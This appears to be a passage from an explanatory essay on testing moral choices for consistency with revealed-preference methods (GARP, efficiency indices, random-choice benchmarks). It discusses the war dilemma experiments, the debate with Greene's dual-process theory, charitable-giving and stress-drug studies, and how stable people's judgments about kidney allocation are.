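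No one can trade lives this way, but the participant could have made a similar gain in the war dilemma by choosing differently. If she had chosen (2, 1) in the first scenario and (1, 3) in the second, 4 million soldiers would have survived across the two wars instead of 2 million, and the number of surviving civilians would still have been 3 million. This describes her mistake more informatively than 0.18 does, but it matters only to someone willing to add up lives across separate wars.

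When choices contain many cycles, the researcher must combine their costs. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) averages the costs of cycles of two choices. The transport agency would score zero by that measure because its only cycle involves three choices.

### An efficiency index of 1 when GARP fails

Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk in each of two scenarios. In the first, each civilian sacrificed saves 1.5 soldiers, and a participant sacrifices all 4 million civilians to save every soldier. The outcome is (0, 6), in millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved. In the second, each civilian sacrificed saves three soldiers, and she spares 1 million of the 2 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, (1, 3). In the first scenario she chose (0, 6) over (1, 4.5), which is better than (1, 3), so she strictly prefers (0, 6) to (1, 3). But in the second she chose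 (1, 3) when (0, 6) was available, so her choices violate GARP.

Yet her efficiency index is 1, because (0, 6) costs exactly as much in the second scenario as the bundle she chose. The slightest reduction in e therefore removes that comparison and breaks the cycle. Such ties arise easily in the war dilemma because every scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk includes the outcome (0, 6). Andrews proves that the probability of this is zero if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and people spend their whole budgets.

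| Measure | (1, 2), then (2, 0) | (0, 6), then (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest consistent set | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.83 | 1 |
| Varian's index, as an average | 0.92 | 1 |
| Money pump index | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The money pump index is above zero exactly when GARP fails, so it detects the second case. But as Andrews points out, it can change abruptly. If the participant had saved slightly fewer soldiers in the second scenario, (0, 6) would have required more resources than her choice, and the index would have fallen from 0.13 straight to zero.

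### A share of a budget and a share of lives

Many economists describe an efficiency index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique objects that waste means spending more than necessary to reach the same level of welfare, and what welfare would be is unclear when no utility function fits the choices. He gives an example with an index of 0.8 in which buying each of two bundles at the other's prices would save 35%. He prefers Polisson and Quah's more careful reading. For the participant above, this means that for any share below 5/6, some utility function fits her choices approximately, in the sense that on each occasion nothing costing less than that share of what she spent would have been better, according to that function, than what she chose.

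A sixth of a shopper's budget is at least money the shopper could have spent on something else. In the war dilemma, shrinking the second budget from 6 to 5 means that a million more soldiers die, or a third of a million more civilians, or some mixture. The index counts all of these as the same loss. It would still be 5/6 if the scenarios involved six and four soldiers instead of 6 million and 4 million, with the civilians scaled down to match.

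A share also depends on where zero is. For a shopper, zero is spending nothing, but a researcher counting lives has to choose a baseline. Suppose the researcher also counts as survivors another 10 million soldiers from country A and country B who are safe whatever happens. The participant's bundles become (1, 12) and (2, 10). The cost ratios become 12.67/13.33 = 0.95 and 15/16 = 0.94, so her efficiency index rises from 0.83 to 0.95, even though her choices and the contradiction between them are the same. Varian once suggested a cut-off of 0.95, for "sentimental reasons", so the choice of baseline could decide whether she counts as nearly rational.

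*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) deals with a similar problem in survey design and uses the Houtman–Maks index, which doesn't require a point to shrink budgets towards. The index is also sensible for decisions about lives, provided the researcher also reports how many lives the contradictions involve.

### When almost any choices pass

The power of a test is the chance that choices not produced by maximizing a utility function would fail it. If the budget lines never cross, the power is zero. For example, a hospital's budget might grow so quickly that each year it can afford everything it could have afforded the year before, and more. Its later choices were unaffordable in earlier years, so only later choices can reveal a preference over earlier ones. The revealed preferences therefore cannot form a cycle, and the hospital passes the test whatever it chooses.

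Even when the lines cross, few people may fail the test. In the two scenarios with prices (4/3, 1) and (3, 1), where the participant can pick any point on each line, the lines cross where 1.2 million civilians are spared. Her choices conflict only if she spares fewer than 1.2 million of the 3 million civilians in the first scenario and more than 1.2 million of the 2 million in the second. Someone who picked points at random would meet each condition 40% of the time, and so would fail only 16% of the time.

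This calculation uses the benchmark that Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, based on Gary Becker's 1962 idea of consumers who choose randomly on their budget lines. For a longer list of choices, the researcher simulates many such consumers and counts how many violate GARP. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which compares a language model's choices with people's, reports that 99.9% of the simulated consumers violated it.

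Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines a test's power with its results by subtracting the share of random choosers who pass from the share of real people who pass. If every real person passed the two-scenario test, which 84% of random choosers pass, the score would be only 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. If 60% of real people passed a test that random choosers never pass, the score would be 0.6. *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) uses this measure to distinguish a success for the theory from a pass on a test so weak that "almost anything goes".

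The efficiency index needs the same subtraction, because a random chooser's index varies with the design. In Kurtz-David and colleagues' experiment, random choosers had a median index of about 0.48, compared with 0.96 for the participants. With only the two war scenarios, most random choosers would score 1.

Tolerating small violations makes a test easier to pass. In one test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices passed 9% of the time when no errors were allowed, 26% when one was allowed and 41% when two were. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, call this tension between fit and power "vexing". A researcher who allows real people some errors should therefore allow simulated random choosers the same number before comparing the two groups.

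### More demanding benchmarks

Random choice is an easy benchmark to beat because hardly anyone ignores the options completely. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, instead simulates people who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random, and measures how the test's power changes with that fraction.

Another approach is to resample the actual choices. Guzmán and colleagues built simulated participants by drawing each scenario's answer independently from the real answers to that scenario, so a simulated participant might combine answers from different people. On average, these composites respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian just as people do, but their answers don't come from a single utility function. They made a median of 45 violations, compared with 61 for random responders. Real participants who make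 far fewer violations than the composites must be doing more than responding to this exchange rate. The method fails if everyone answers alike, because the composites are then as consistent as the real participants.

Resampling and random choice can both still miss differences between designs. Echenique describes a person who spends almost all her money on one good the first time and on another the second time. Her efficiency index is about 0.2 with one pair of budgets, but she passes the test with another pair. Random choosers would do equally well on both pairs, because the pairs differ only in how the goods are labelled.

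Guzmán and colleagues' one-slip benchmark tests whether people are as consistent as someone who maximizes a utility function but makes a single mistake. They took participants with no violations and changed one of each participant's 21 answers at random. About 39% of the resulting agents still had no violations, and 76% had seven or fewer. Matching this benchmark is much harder than beating chance. But the benchmark assumes that a mistaken answer is equally likely to be any of the other options, whereas in random utility models people are more likely to confuse options they value almost equally.

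### Passing without weighing or deliberating

Someone who always spares all the civilians passes GARP automatically. Each of her choices reveals a preference for sparing more civilians over sparing fewer, so her preferences cannot form a cycle. Someone who always saves all the soldiers passes for the same reason. Both have an efficiency index of 1 and beat every benchmark above, but they may be following a rule without comparing the numbers. If many participants answer this way, a high pass rate is weak evidence that participants weigh civilians against soldiers.

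Guzmán and colleagues dealt with this by separately examining the participants who sometimes chose a compromise. They also calculated how hard the test was to pass for each number of compromises. Random responders made the most violations, a median of 63, when they compromised in six or seven scenarios.

Even consistent compromises don't show that anyone deliberated. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested a worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and recorded how often its throat pumped in each. When they diluted a stream, the worm had to pump more often to swallow the same amount of that food.

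The worms' average choices on seven budget lines contained no violations. This is weak evidence of maximization, since random choices would pass on those lines 87% of the time. Each worm faced only one pair of densities, so the result describes the worms on average, not any individual worm. Katzen and colleagues then used their measurements to predict choices on a harder set of 11 lines, which random choices pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices also contained no violations.

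The worm chooses food by bending its head further towards the more attractive side as it moves. Katzen and colleagues conclude that satisfying GARP does not require reasoning or prove that any took place. A triage nurse whose decisions satisfy GARP may have thought hard about each patient or acted from habit.

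## Experiments that tested moral choices for consistency

In 2016 Guzmán and colleagues gave the war dilemma to 1,745 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned $1 for a session of about 15 minutes and answered each of the 21 scenarios twice. The scenarios put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk, and each civilian sacrificed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so sacrificing civilians always reduced total deaths. The researchers asked participants what they felt was morally right, even if it differed from what they thought was right.

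The story changed between the two rounds, but the numbers of lives at stake stayed the same. In the baseline version, or frame, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other round, 845 participants read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

### Compromisers, flip-floppers and extreme responders

Fifteen of the 21 scenarios offered at least one middle option as a compromise, and 71% of participants chose one at some point. Accidental clicks can't explain so many compromises, because in every frame, 85% of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and compromisers chose a middle option 58% of the time when there was one.

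The other participants chose only extremes. Some gave the same answer 21 times, either sparing all the civilians or saving all the soldiers. The rest switched between the two, and Guzmán and colleagues call them flip-floppers.

On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when the exchange rate was higher, meaning that each civilian sacrificed saved more soldiers. In the six scenarios that offered only the two extremes, more participants sacrificed the civilians as the rate rose.

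### How many participants satisfied GARP

In the baseline frame, 71% of participants had no GARP violations, compared with 77% when the civilians supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. Among participants who compromised, the figures were 59%, 64% and 58%, respectively. The table compares the baseline answers, in which a participant could commit up to 152 violations, with the simulated benchmarks from the previous section.

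| Baseline frame | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Compromisers | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Flip-floppers | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Random responders | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Composites of different people's answers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent people with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

Real participants did far better than the composites, so they must have been doing more than reacting to the exchange rate. They even did better than otherwise consistent people who make a single mistake.

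Extreme responders inflate the overall pass rate because they can't violate GARP. In the table's baseline frame, 29% of all participants had at least one violation, compared with 41% of compromisers and 47% of flip-floppers. These figures imply that extreme responders made up roughly 30% to 40% of the sample. Without them, the pass rate would fall from 71% to between 53% and 59%. This is still far above any benchmark based on chance, but it means that nearly half of the participants who could violate GARP did so at least once.

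Most of those failures were small. In the baseline frame, 90% of people who compromised six or seven times had seven or fewer violations, even though the test is hardest for them.

These figures don't show that people are more consistent about lives than about money. None of the people whom Kurtz-David and colleagues scanned satisfied GARP when dividing money, but each made 108 choices from complete lines. Small variations in judgment had far more chances to produce a violation in those choices than in 21 choices from short menus.

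### How consent changed the weights

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated how much participants valued civilians relative to soldiers. They averaged the answers to each scenario and fitted a utility function to the averages, separately for each frame:

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ).

As before, c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much civilians count, and at 0.5 the two groups count equally. The parameter σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the exchange rate. The estimates of σ were all close to 2, and when σ is exactly 2 the function simplifies to √(αc) + √((1−α)s). If α is also 0.5, this ranks outcomes exactly as √c + √s does, so the imaginary person in earlier sections closely resembles the average participant in the frame where civilians supported the war.

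The trade-off weight depends on both α and how many people in each group are already safe, so the table gives the weight for outcomes with equal numbers safe. The last column applies the fitted function to the scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk and 1.5 soldiers saved per civilian.

| Frame | α | Soldiers per civilian, equal numbers safe | Soldiers saved, of 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 0.98 | 3.6 million |
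| Civilians opposed it, soldiers conscripted | 0.61 | 1.25 | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.09 | 1.6 million |

The value of a civilian relative to a soldier more than doubled from the top row to the bottom, though the number of lives at stake was the same. These figures are averages, so the functions may not describe any individual participant.

Individual answers changed in the same direction. Guzmán and colleagues counted an answer as incoherent if a participant spared more civilians who supported the war than civilians who opposed it, or saved more volunteers than conscripts. Sixty-nine percent of participants gave no incoherent answers, compared with less than 1% of the composites. The figure was 62% among the 1,378 participants who did not repeat one extreme answer throughout.

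78% of participants answered differently in their two frames. Of those, 49% had no GARP violations in either frame, and 86% had at most seven in each. A single utility function therefore often fits a person's answers within one frame, but pooling answers from both frames can make a consistent person look inconsistent.

To see how, take a participant who considers two wars. In the first, 4 million conscripts are at risk, and her options are (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4), in millions of civilians spared and soldiers saved. She chooses (1, 2), which means she accepts the deaths of a million civilians to save 2 million conscripts. In the second, 7 million volunteers are at risk, and her options are (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7). She chooses (2, 0), because she won't sacrifice a million civilians even for 3 million people who agreed to fight. Pooling the two answers would require

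u(1, 2) ≥ u(2, 0) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2),

which is impossible. Her answers make sense once the researcher notices that a saved conscript and a saved volunteer are different goods to her.

Guzmán and colleagues interpret the change between frames as evidence that the mind builds a temporary utility function for each situation and discards it afterwards. But a participant could instead have one permanent function with separate terms for conscripts, volunteers, civilians who support a war and civilians who oppose it. Each frame would then reveal a different part of that function. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Either way, a weight measured in a war fought by conscripts can't be applied to one fought by volunteers.

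### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues designed the experiment partly to test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, calls the theory perhaps the most influential account of moral reasoning to come out of research on sacrificial dilemmas. Kahane's *On the Wrong Track* (2012) separates it into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that automatic processing generates deontological judgments, such as that it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save others. The second is that controlled processing generates utilitarian judgments.

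In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Greene had also suggested that the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that works as an absolute demand, so the mind cannot weigh it against the number of people saved. That would explain why the trolley problem feels impossible to resolve. They described the idea as speculative and called for tests of it.

If the alarm were absolute, people facing the war dilemma should choose one extreme or the other and compromise only by accident. But their compromises were too common and too orderly to be accidents. Guzmán and colleagues simulated accidental compromises by taking the answers of extreme responders and of flip-floppers with no violations, then replacing some of each person's answers with random compromises, as many as real participants had chosen. Where the test was hardest, only 27% of these simulated people had seven or fewer violations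 in the baseline frame, compared with 90% of real participants.

Greene responded in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment…* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromises. He argued in part that it allows judgments to respond to how many people an action saves, and he cited a paper with Amitai Shenhav in which emotional reactions and utilitarian assessments "are integrated" into one overall judgment. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues said he had missed their main point, which was that his theory can't explain compromises *that satisfy GARP*. The paper with Shenhav measured how acceptable people found extreme actions, and gave no procedure for choosing how many civilians should die. They argued that without a step that picks the best available option, nothing in the theory would keep a person's compromises consistent from one scenario to the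 next.

This is a fair criticism of the theory as Greene had published it, but the missing step is easy to add. Suppose an emotional process gives each option a score of √c, which rises as more civilians are spared. A reasoning process gives each option a score of √s, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. She often compromises but never violates GARP, because she always maximizes √c + √s. Her answers would be identical to those of someone with a single system that maximized the same function.

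GARP can therefore rule out accounts of moral judgment that predict choices no single function would fit. It counts strongly against the idea that most participants respond to an absolute alarm, and against the idea that people alternate unpredictably between two responses. It can't distinguish one process from two when both accounts predict the same choices, so that question needs a different kind of evidence. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that the two processes may not differ in speed, but cites studies of patients with brain lesions as the best evidence that there are two. Whether people's choices satisfy GARP has no bearing on that evidence.

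### Could participants have reasoned their way to consistency?

Guzmán and colleagues also conclude that the judgments must have been intuitive. A person's answers to the 21 scenarios can reveal up to 435 relations between outcomes. They argue that staying consistent by reasoning would require remembering these relations and checking each new answer against them, which no one could do. They infer that participants who compromised consistently must have used an unconscious system that finds the best option each time. They add that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

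A person can make consistent choices without remembering her earlier answers or comparing the value of a civilian with that of a soldier. Suppose she always saves half of each group. If S soldiers are at risk and sacrificing C civilians would save them all, she spares C/2 civilians and saves S/2 soldiers. On a complete line, this choice maximizes c × s, the civilians spared multiplied by the soldiers saved. If each civilian sacrificed saves r = S/C soldiers, the product is c(S − rc), which is highest when c = S/(2r) = C/2. Her choices fit one utility function, so she will never violate GARP on complete lines, however many wars she considers.

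The participants can't all have followed this rule, because it saves half the soldiers at every exchange rate, and the share that participants saved rose with the rate. Some may have followed it, and others may have followed rules that do respond to the rate. A person who consciously adopts a rule at the start and applies it to each scenario will be consistent without having to remember earlier answers, as long as the rule matches some utility function. The memory argument rules out only the possibility that people work out each answer afresh and then check it against all the others.

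### Weaknesses of the war dilemma

Participants judged an imaginary war in which they had no part, and their answers affected no one. The answers are therefore evidence about moral judgment, but only weak evidence about what a general or a minister would do. Guzmán and colleagues also analysed only people who finished the survey, passed two attention checks and correctly answered a question about English. This is sensible for studying how people judge, but it means the pass rates for consistency describe only attentive respondents.

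Rounding slightly distorted the options on the menus. With 6 million soldiers at risk and 1.5 saved per civilian, sacrificing 1 million civilians should leave 4.5 million soldiers dead, and sacrificing 3 million should leave 1.5 million dead. The sample menu that Guzmán and colleagues reproduce lists 5 million and 2 million instead. This made two of the three compromises worse than the stated rate implied but did not change either extreme. If it affected how often people compromised, it probably made them do so less often.

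Because the options were in whole millions, the test could also miss small changes in participants' preferences. A participant whose ideal answer shifted by 200,000 civilians between scenarios would often have chosen the same option. This makes the absolute pass rate hard to interpret. The comparison with simulated participants is more trustworthy because they chose from the same menus.

A less obvious problem is that participants saw numbers of deaths, whereas the test counts lives spared and saved. The difference matters because the number of people at risk changes between scenarios. The woman who chose (1, 2) in the first war and (2, 0) in the second would have violated GARP if both wars had been in the same frame. But on her screen, she chose 1 million civilian and 2 million soldier deaths over 4 million soldier deaths in the first war, and 7 million soldier deaths over 1 million civilian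 and 4 million soldier deaths in the second.

Those choices imply the following ranking of death tolls, from least bad to worst:

1. 1 million civilians and 2 million soldiers
2. No civilians and 4 million soldiers
3. No civilians and 7 million soldiers
4. 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers

This ranking contains no contradiction. She might think that halving the number of dead soldiers justifies killing a million civilians, but that reducing it from 7 million to 4 million does not. Some of the participants who failed the test may therefore have been consistent about the quantities they were looking at. We can't tell how many from the published pass rates, but anyone with the individual answers could run the test both ways.

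### Giving away real money

Experiments on generosity add real consequences. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller published a test of whether people's giving satisfies GARP, using a version of the dictator game. In the ordinary game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to someone else. Andreoni and Miller varied the amount of money and the price of giving, so that a euro given up might provide the other person with more than a euro or less. The options then form a budget line whose goods are money for oneself and money for the other person. If someone has €20 and the recipient gets only a third of whatever she gives up, the line is

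own money + 3 × recipient's money = 20.

A trade-off weight in this game is the amount of their own money a person would give up for the recipient to get one more euro. It measures generosity towards a particular person, not an impartial judgment about whose life to save. An extreme responder who always keeps everything passes GARP automatically, just as one who always spares the civilians does.

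In *Testing consumer theory*, Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017) tested the idea outside the laboratory. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to more than 25,000 people asking for donations to a project for disadvantaged children. An anonymous donor had pledged up to €60,000, and the letters differed in how he would use it. In one version he simply gave the money. In the others he added 50 cents for each euro donated, matched each donation in full, matched only donations above €50, or added €20 to any donation.

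Each offer creates a different budget line between the money a person keeps and the money the project receives. Adena and colleagues analysed 18,725 recipients, of whom 780 gave a total of €75,350. People responded to the terms, with the average gift falling from €132 without matching to €101 with the 50-cent match and €92 with the full match. Including the lead donor's contribution, however, the project received more per gift as the match increased.

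Adena and colleagues first compared the groups who had received different letters. The data were compatible with 13 of 14 predictions that follow from the theory. The exception involved the rule that only donations above €50 would be matched. If people's preferences were convex, meaning that they like mixtures of two goods at least as much as the extremes, those who would otherwise have given less than €50 should have had no reason to give just over €50 instead. But donations bunched slightly above €50, perhaps because people didn't want to look cheap.

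Testing individuals was harder, because each person received only one letter and a single choice can't violate GARP. Adena and colleagues chose this design because a person's income or tastes may change before a second letter arrives months later. To test individuals, they estimated what each donor would have given in response to another letter, using that letter's average effect and the donor's sex, ticket purchases and residence (in Munich or elsewhere). They found contradictions between the actual and predicted gifts for 88 of 466 donors, and concluded that at least 80% of donors behaved consistently with GARP.

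One comparison suggests treating that figure with caution. A gift of €40 brings the project €60 under both the 50-cent match and the flat €20 supplement. Smaller gifts bring the project more under the supplement, and larger gifts bring it more under the match. A donor who gives less than €40 under the match but more than €40 under the supplement is therefore inconsistent, because each time she rejects the gift she chose under the other scheme, even though the same gift would now bring the project more. Of the 48 people who gave less than €40 under the match, the model predicted that 46 would have given more than €40 under the supplement. It predicted no violations in the opposite direction among 103 donors.

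This lopsided result probably reflects the predictions more than the donors. A model given only a few facts about a donor will predict something close to a typical gift, which was well above €40. Nearly everyone who gave unusually little will therefore appear to contradict themselves, whatever their reasons. Adena and colleagues attribute some of the violations to people who would have given nothing without the €20 supplement. When they kept only the donors they expected to give more than €20 anyway, the 46 violations fell to 23.

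The budget lines also crossed far from where most people gave, which made some violations unlikely from the start. The field experiment is therefore good evidence that donors as a group responded sensibly to prices with real money at stake, but much weaker evidence that any particular donor was consistent. The 80% isn't directly comparable to the 71% from the war dilemma because the two figures measure different things.

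### Consistency under stress

People often make safety-critical decisions under stress, and weights measured in calm conditions may not apply then. The frames in the war dilemma pose a similar problem. A person might be consistently selfish when calm and consistently generous when stressed, and only a test that pools both sets of choices would reveal the change.

In *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) ran a test of this kind. They gave 129 healthy adults hydrocortisone (which raises levels of the stress hormone cortisol), yohimbine (which increases noradrenaline release), both drugs, or a placebo. Participants played a version of Andreoni and Miller's game once before taking the pills and three times afterwards, over about three and a half hours. They made 160 decisions, half about a best friend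 and half about a stranger. After each round, the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision, posting the friend's share and handing the stranger's to someone they met on campus.

Lüpken and colleagues computed each participant's efficiency index from all four rounds together and found that neither drug affected it or how much people shared. Pooling the rounds could have revealed a shift in preferences that separate tests would have missed, but the drugs didn't change how generous people were, so the experiment doesn't show how consistent people would be if stress did alter their values. The results are also more informative about cortisol than noradrenaline. Hydrocortisone raised cortisol sharply, but alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme used as an indirect marker of noradrenaline, gave no clear sign that yohimbine had worked.

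Researchers in Utrecht returned to the war dilemma to compare civilians with military personnel, who might one day face a similar choice. *Differences in Moral Decision-Making between Military Personnel and Civilians* (van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2025) reports that 256 members of the military chose a compromise in an average of 6.5 scenarios, compared with 7.7 for 196 civilians. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was 6.1. *Performing when it matters*, a 2026 dissertation from Utrecht, reports that the proportions of compromisers and extreme responders did not differ significantly between military personnel and civilians in a larger sample of 670 people. However, civilians tended to save more soldiers, and military personnel were more confident in their answers.

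The Utrecht group then tested the same two drugs on military personnel. The Ministry of Defence funded the trial, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, according to its record in CTIS, a register of clinical trials. The entry on MedPath, another trial database, lists the number of "violations in rationality" among the main outcomes, so the researchers had planned the consistency test in advance. They divided 100 participants into four groups of about 25 and used a version of the story in which all the soldiers were willing to fight.

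Consistency scores, for which 1 means no GARP violations, were close to 0.99 with the placebo. The estimated effects were an increase of 0.002 for yohimbine and a decrease of 0.005 for hydrocortisone, neither distinguishable from zero. The estimates are precise enough that either drug alone is unlikely to lower scores by more than about 0.02. Military personnel therefore seem to remain about as consistent under stress as without it, at least when drugs induce the stress.

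It is much less certain whether people keep the same weights under the drugs. The drugs had no detectable effect on how often participants spared all the civilians, saved all the soldiers or compromised, but the estimates were so imprecise that the trial could have missed large effects. Each participant also answered in only one condition, so the trial could not compare the same person's choices with and without the drugs. A group that came to value soldiers' lives much more under stress could still score 0.99 if it applied the new weight in every scenario.

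## Unstable answers, rules of thumb and unresolved conflict

A test such as GARP assumes that a person would give the same answers if asked again. If her answers change from week to week, or depend on how the question is framed, she may have no single set of weights to infer.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study of kidney choices and 82 for a second. They asked each person to make 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs of patients were random combinations of features, but six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to notice. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who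 gave at least 300 answers.

Three of the six pairs in each study were easy, and over 99% of answers to them favoured the same patient. Participants gave their own usual answer to these pairs at least 99% of the time, but only 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs in the second study. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers to controversial pairs at around 10% to 18% across the two studies. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

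Misclicks probably explain little of this. In the second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back to change the choice less than 2% of the time.

The scale runs from 50% to 100% because it compares each answer with that person's more frequent answer. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. Participants scored 86% on the choice between Patient A, with 10 years to gain and one dependant, and Patient B, with 20 years and none. The near-even split between those two patients therefore came mostly from people disagreeing with each other, and much less from people answering at random. But someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will still give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time.

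Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the remaining answers, to pairs that appeared only once, implied the same weights in every session. They trained a separate statistical model on each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study). They then counted how often two models predicted the same choice. The table gives the average agreement for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

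| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated person who always follows one fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the first and third rows as evidence that participants change how they decide from one session to the next. But the gap could also arise if a person's weights stayed fixed and they sometimes made mistakes when the options were close. Their session models would then agree less than those of a simulated person who never makes mistakes.

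The small gap between the first two rows probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. More data makes a model less erratic, and the models used to compare different participants learned from all of each person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as many answers as the models used to compare people with themselves.

Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm one person to save others, change at a similar rate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same acts three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues' summary, between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their answer on whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

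An earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that the changes in people's judgments could not easily be put down to their having thought of better reasons in the meantime. It also found that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires on moral values.

### Changing the format of the question

Repeating a question word for word shows how much answers vary when nothing else changes, while changing its format can shift them in a particular direction. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared two acts in six studies with 719 participants. In one, someone directly kills one person to save many others. In the other, someone kills one person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they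 rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they rated them side by side.

This is probably because "many" lives saved is hard to evaluate without a smaller number for comparison, whereas killing someone directly seems bad on its own. The separate ratings suggest that avoiding a direct killing matters more than saving the additional lives, while the joint ratings suggest that it matters less. In the war dilemma, a participant could defend the change in weights by pointing to new facts in the story, but here the facts stayed the same.

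Landy and colleagues found further reversals when they compared choosing and rating with matching, a task in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good. Participants more often favoured the direct killing that saved many people when matching than when choosing or rating.

If groups who see different formats give different answers, that doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this objection to earlier work on the wording of moral questions. The objection is weaker against Landy and colleagues, who also found the reversals when the same people answered in both formats.

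People can answer differently under different question formats and still be consistent. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) asked participants about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone switched it to a track where it would kill one. Of those asked "Is it morally acceptable to switch?", 70% said yes, compared with 36% of those asked "Is it morally required?" A person can think that switching is allowed but optional, without contradiction. A researcher who treated both questions as measures of the same preference would infer opposite majorities.

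### Noise near indifference

The simplest explanation for changing answers is that people have stable weights but apply them imprecisely. A small fluctuation in attention or mood can then tip the choice when two patients seem almost equally deserving, but not when one seems far more deserving.

Boerstler and colleagues tested this against two rival explanations: that participants hurried, and that they had too many features to keep in mind. In the second study, participants spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the choice between Patients A and B, which counts against hurrying. Participants also gave their usual answer 99% of the time to an easy pair that differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, which counts against the second explanation.

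The researchers measured how close each decision was by estimating a set of weights for each participant, scoring each patient with those weights, and taking the difference between the two scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with a larger difference gave more stable answers. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the participants in the same order.

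Part of this correlation comes from the estimation method, because the researchers estimated each participant's weights from all of her answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If she alternated between two patients, the method would tend to give them similar scores. A cleaner test would be to estimate her weights from the other pairs and then predict which repeated pairs she would answer inconsistently.

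Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found less support for difficulty as the cause. They report in *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a post on the Imperfect Cognitions blog, that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were not notably less stable than answers to other moral questions, although philosophers construct the dilemmas to be difficult. This doesn't contradict the kidney results, because questions that are hard in general can be easy for a particular person. Someone with a firm view about killing, for example, will find most sacrificial dilemmas easy.

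If close calls do cause the instability, the choices that reveal most about a person's weights are also ones she is likely to change, because they are between patients she ranks almost equally. A researcher learns very little from finding that she prefers a patient with 25 years to gain over one with 5, but can narrow her weights considerably by finding out whether she would give up 10 years for one dependant.

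People who are close to indifferent don't always answer at random. Sheskin and Baumard also asked about a trolley with one person on each track. Someone who counted only lives would find both outcomes equally good and so accept switching, but only 28% of people said switching was acceptable. When each track had a painting on it instead, 60% said so. Most people apparently need a reason to redirect a threat from one person to another, so when the number of lives is equal, they favour leaving the trolley alone. Choices between kidney patients have no such default, because someone has to receive the kidney.

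### Rules of thumb

People may not weigh the features at all. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, all 20 participants faced a choice with the same features as the one between Patients A and B, and 12 chose A. Participants' reasons had little in common. One chose B because B would gain more years. Another thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. A third chose A because ten years would let a child grow up before losing a parent.

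Other participants described more elaborate rules. One looked first at years of life and considered dependants only if the years were close. Another gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour and then gave more weight to some features. Seven of the 20 ignored differences they thought too small to matter, such as two years on the waiting list.

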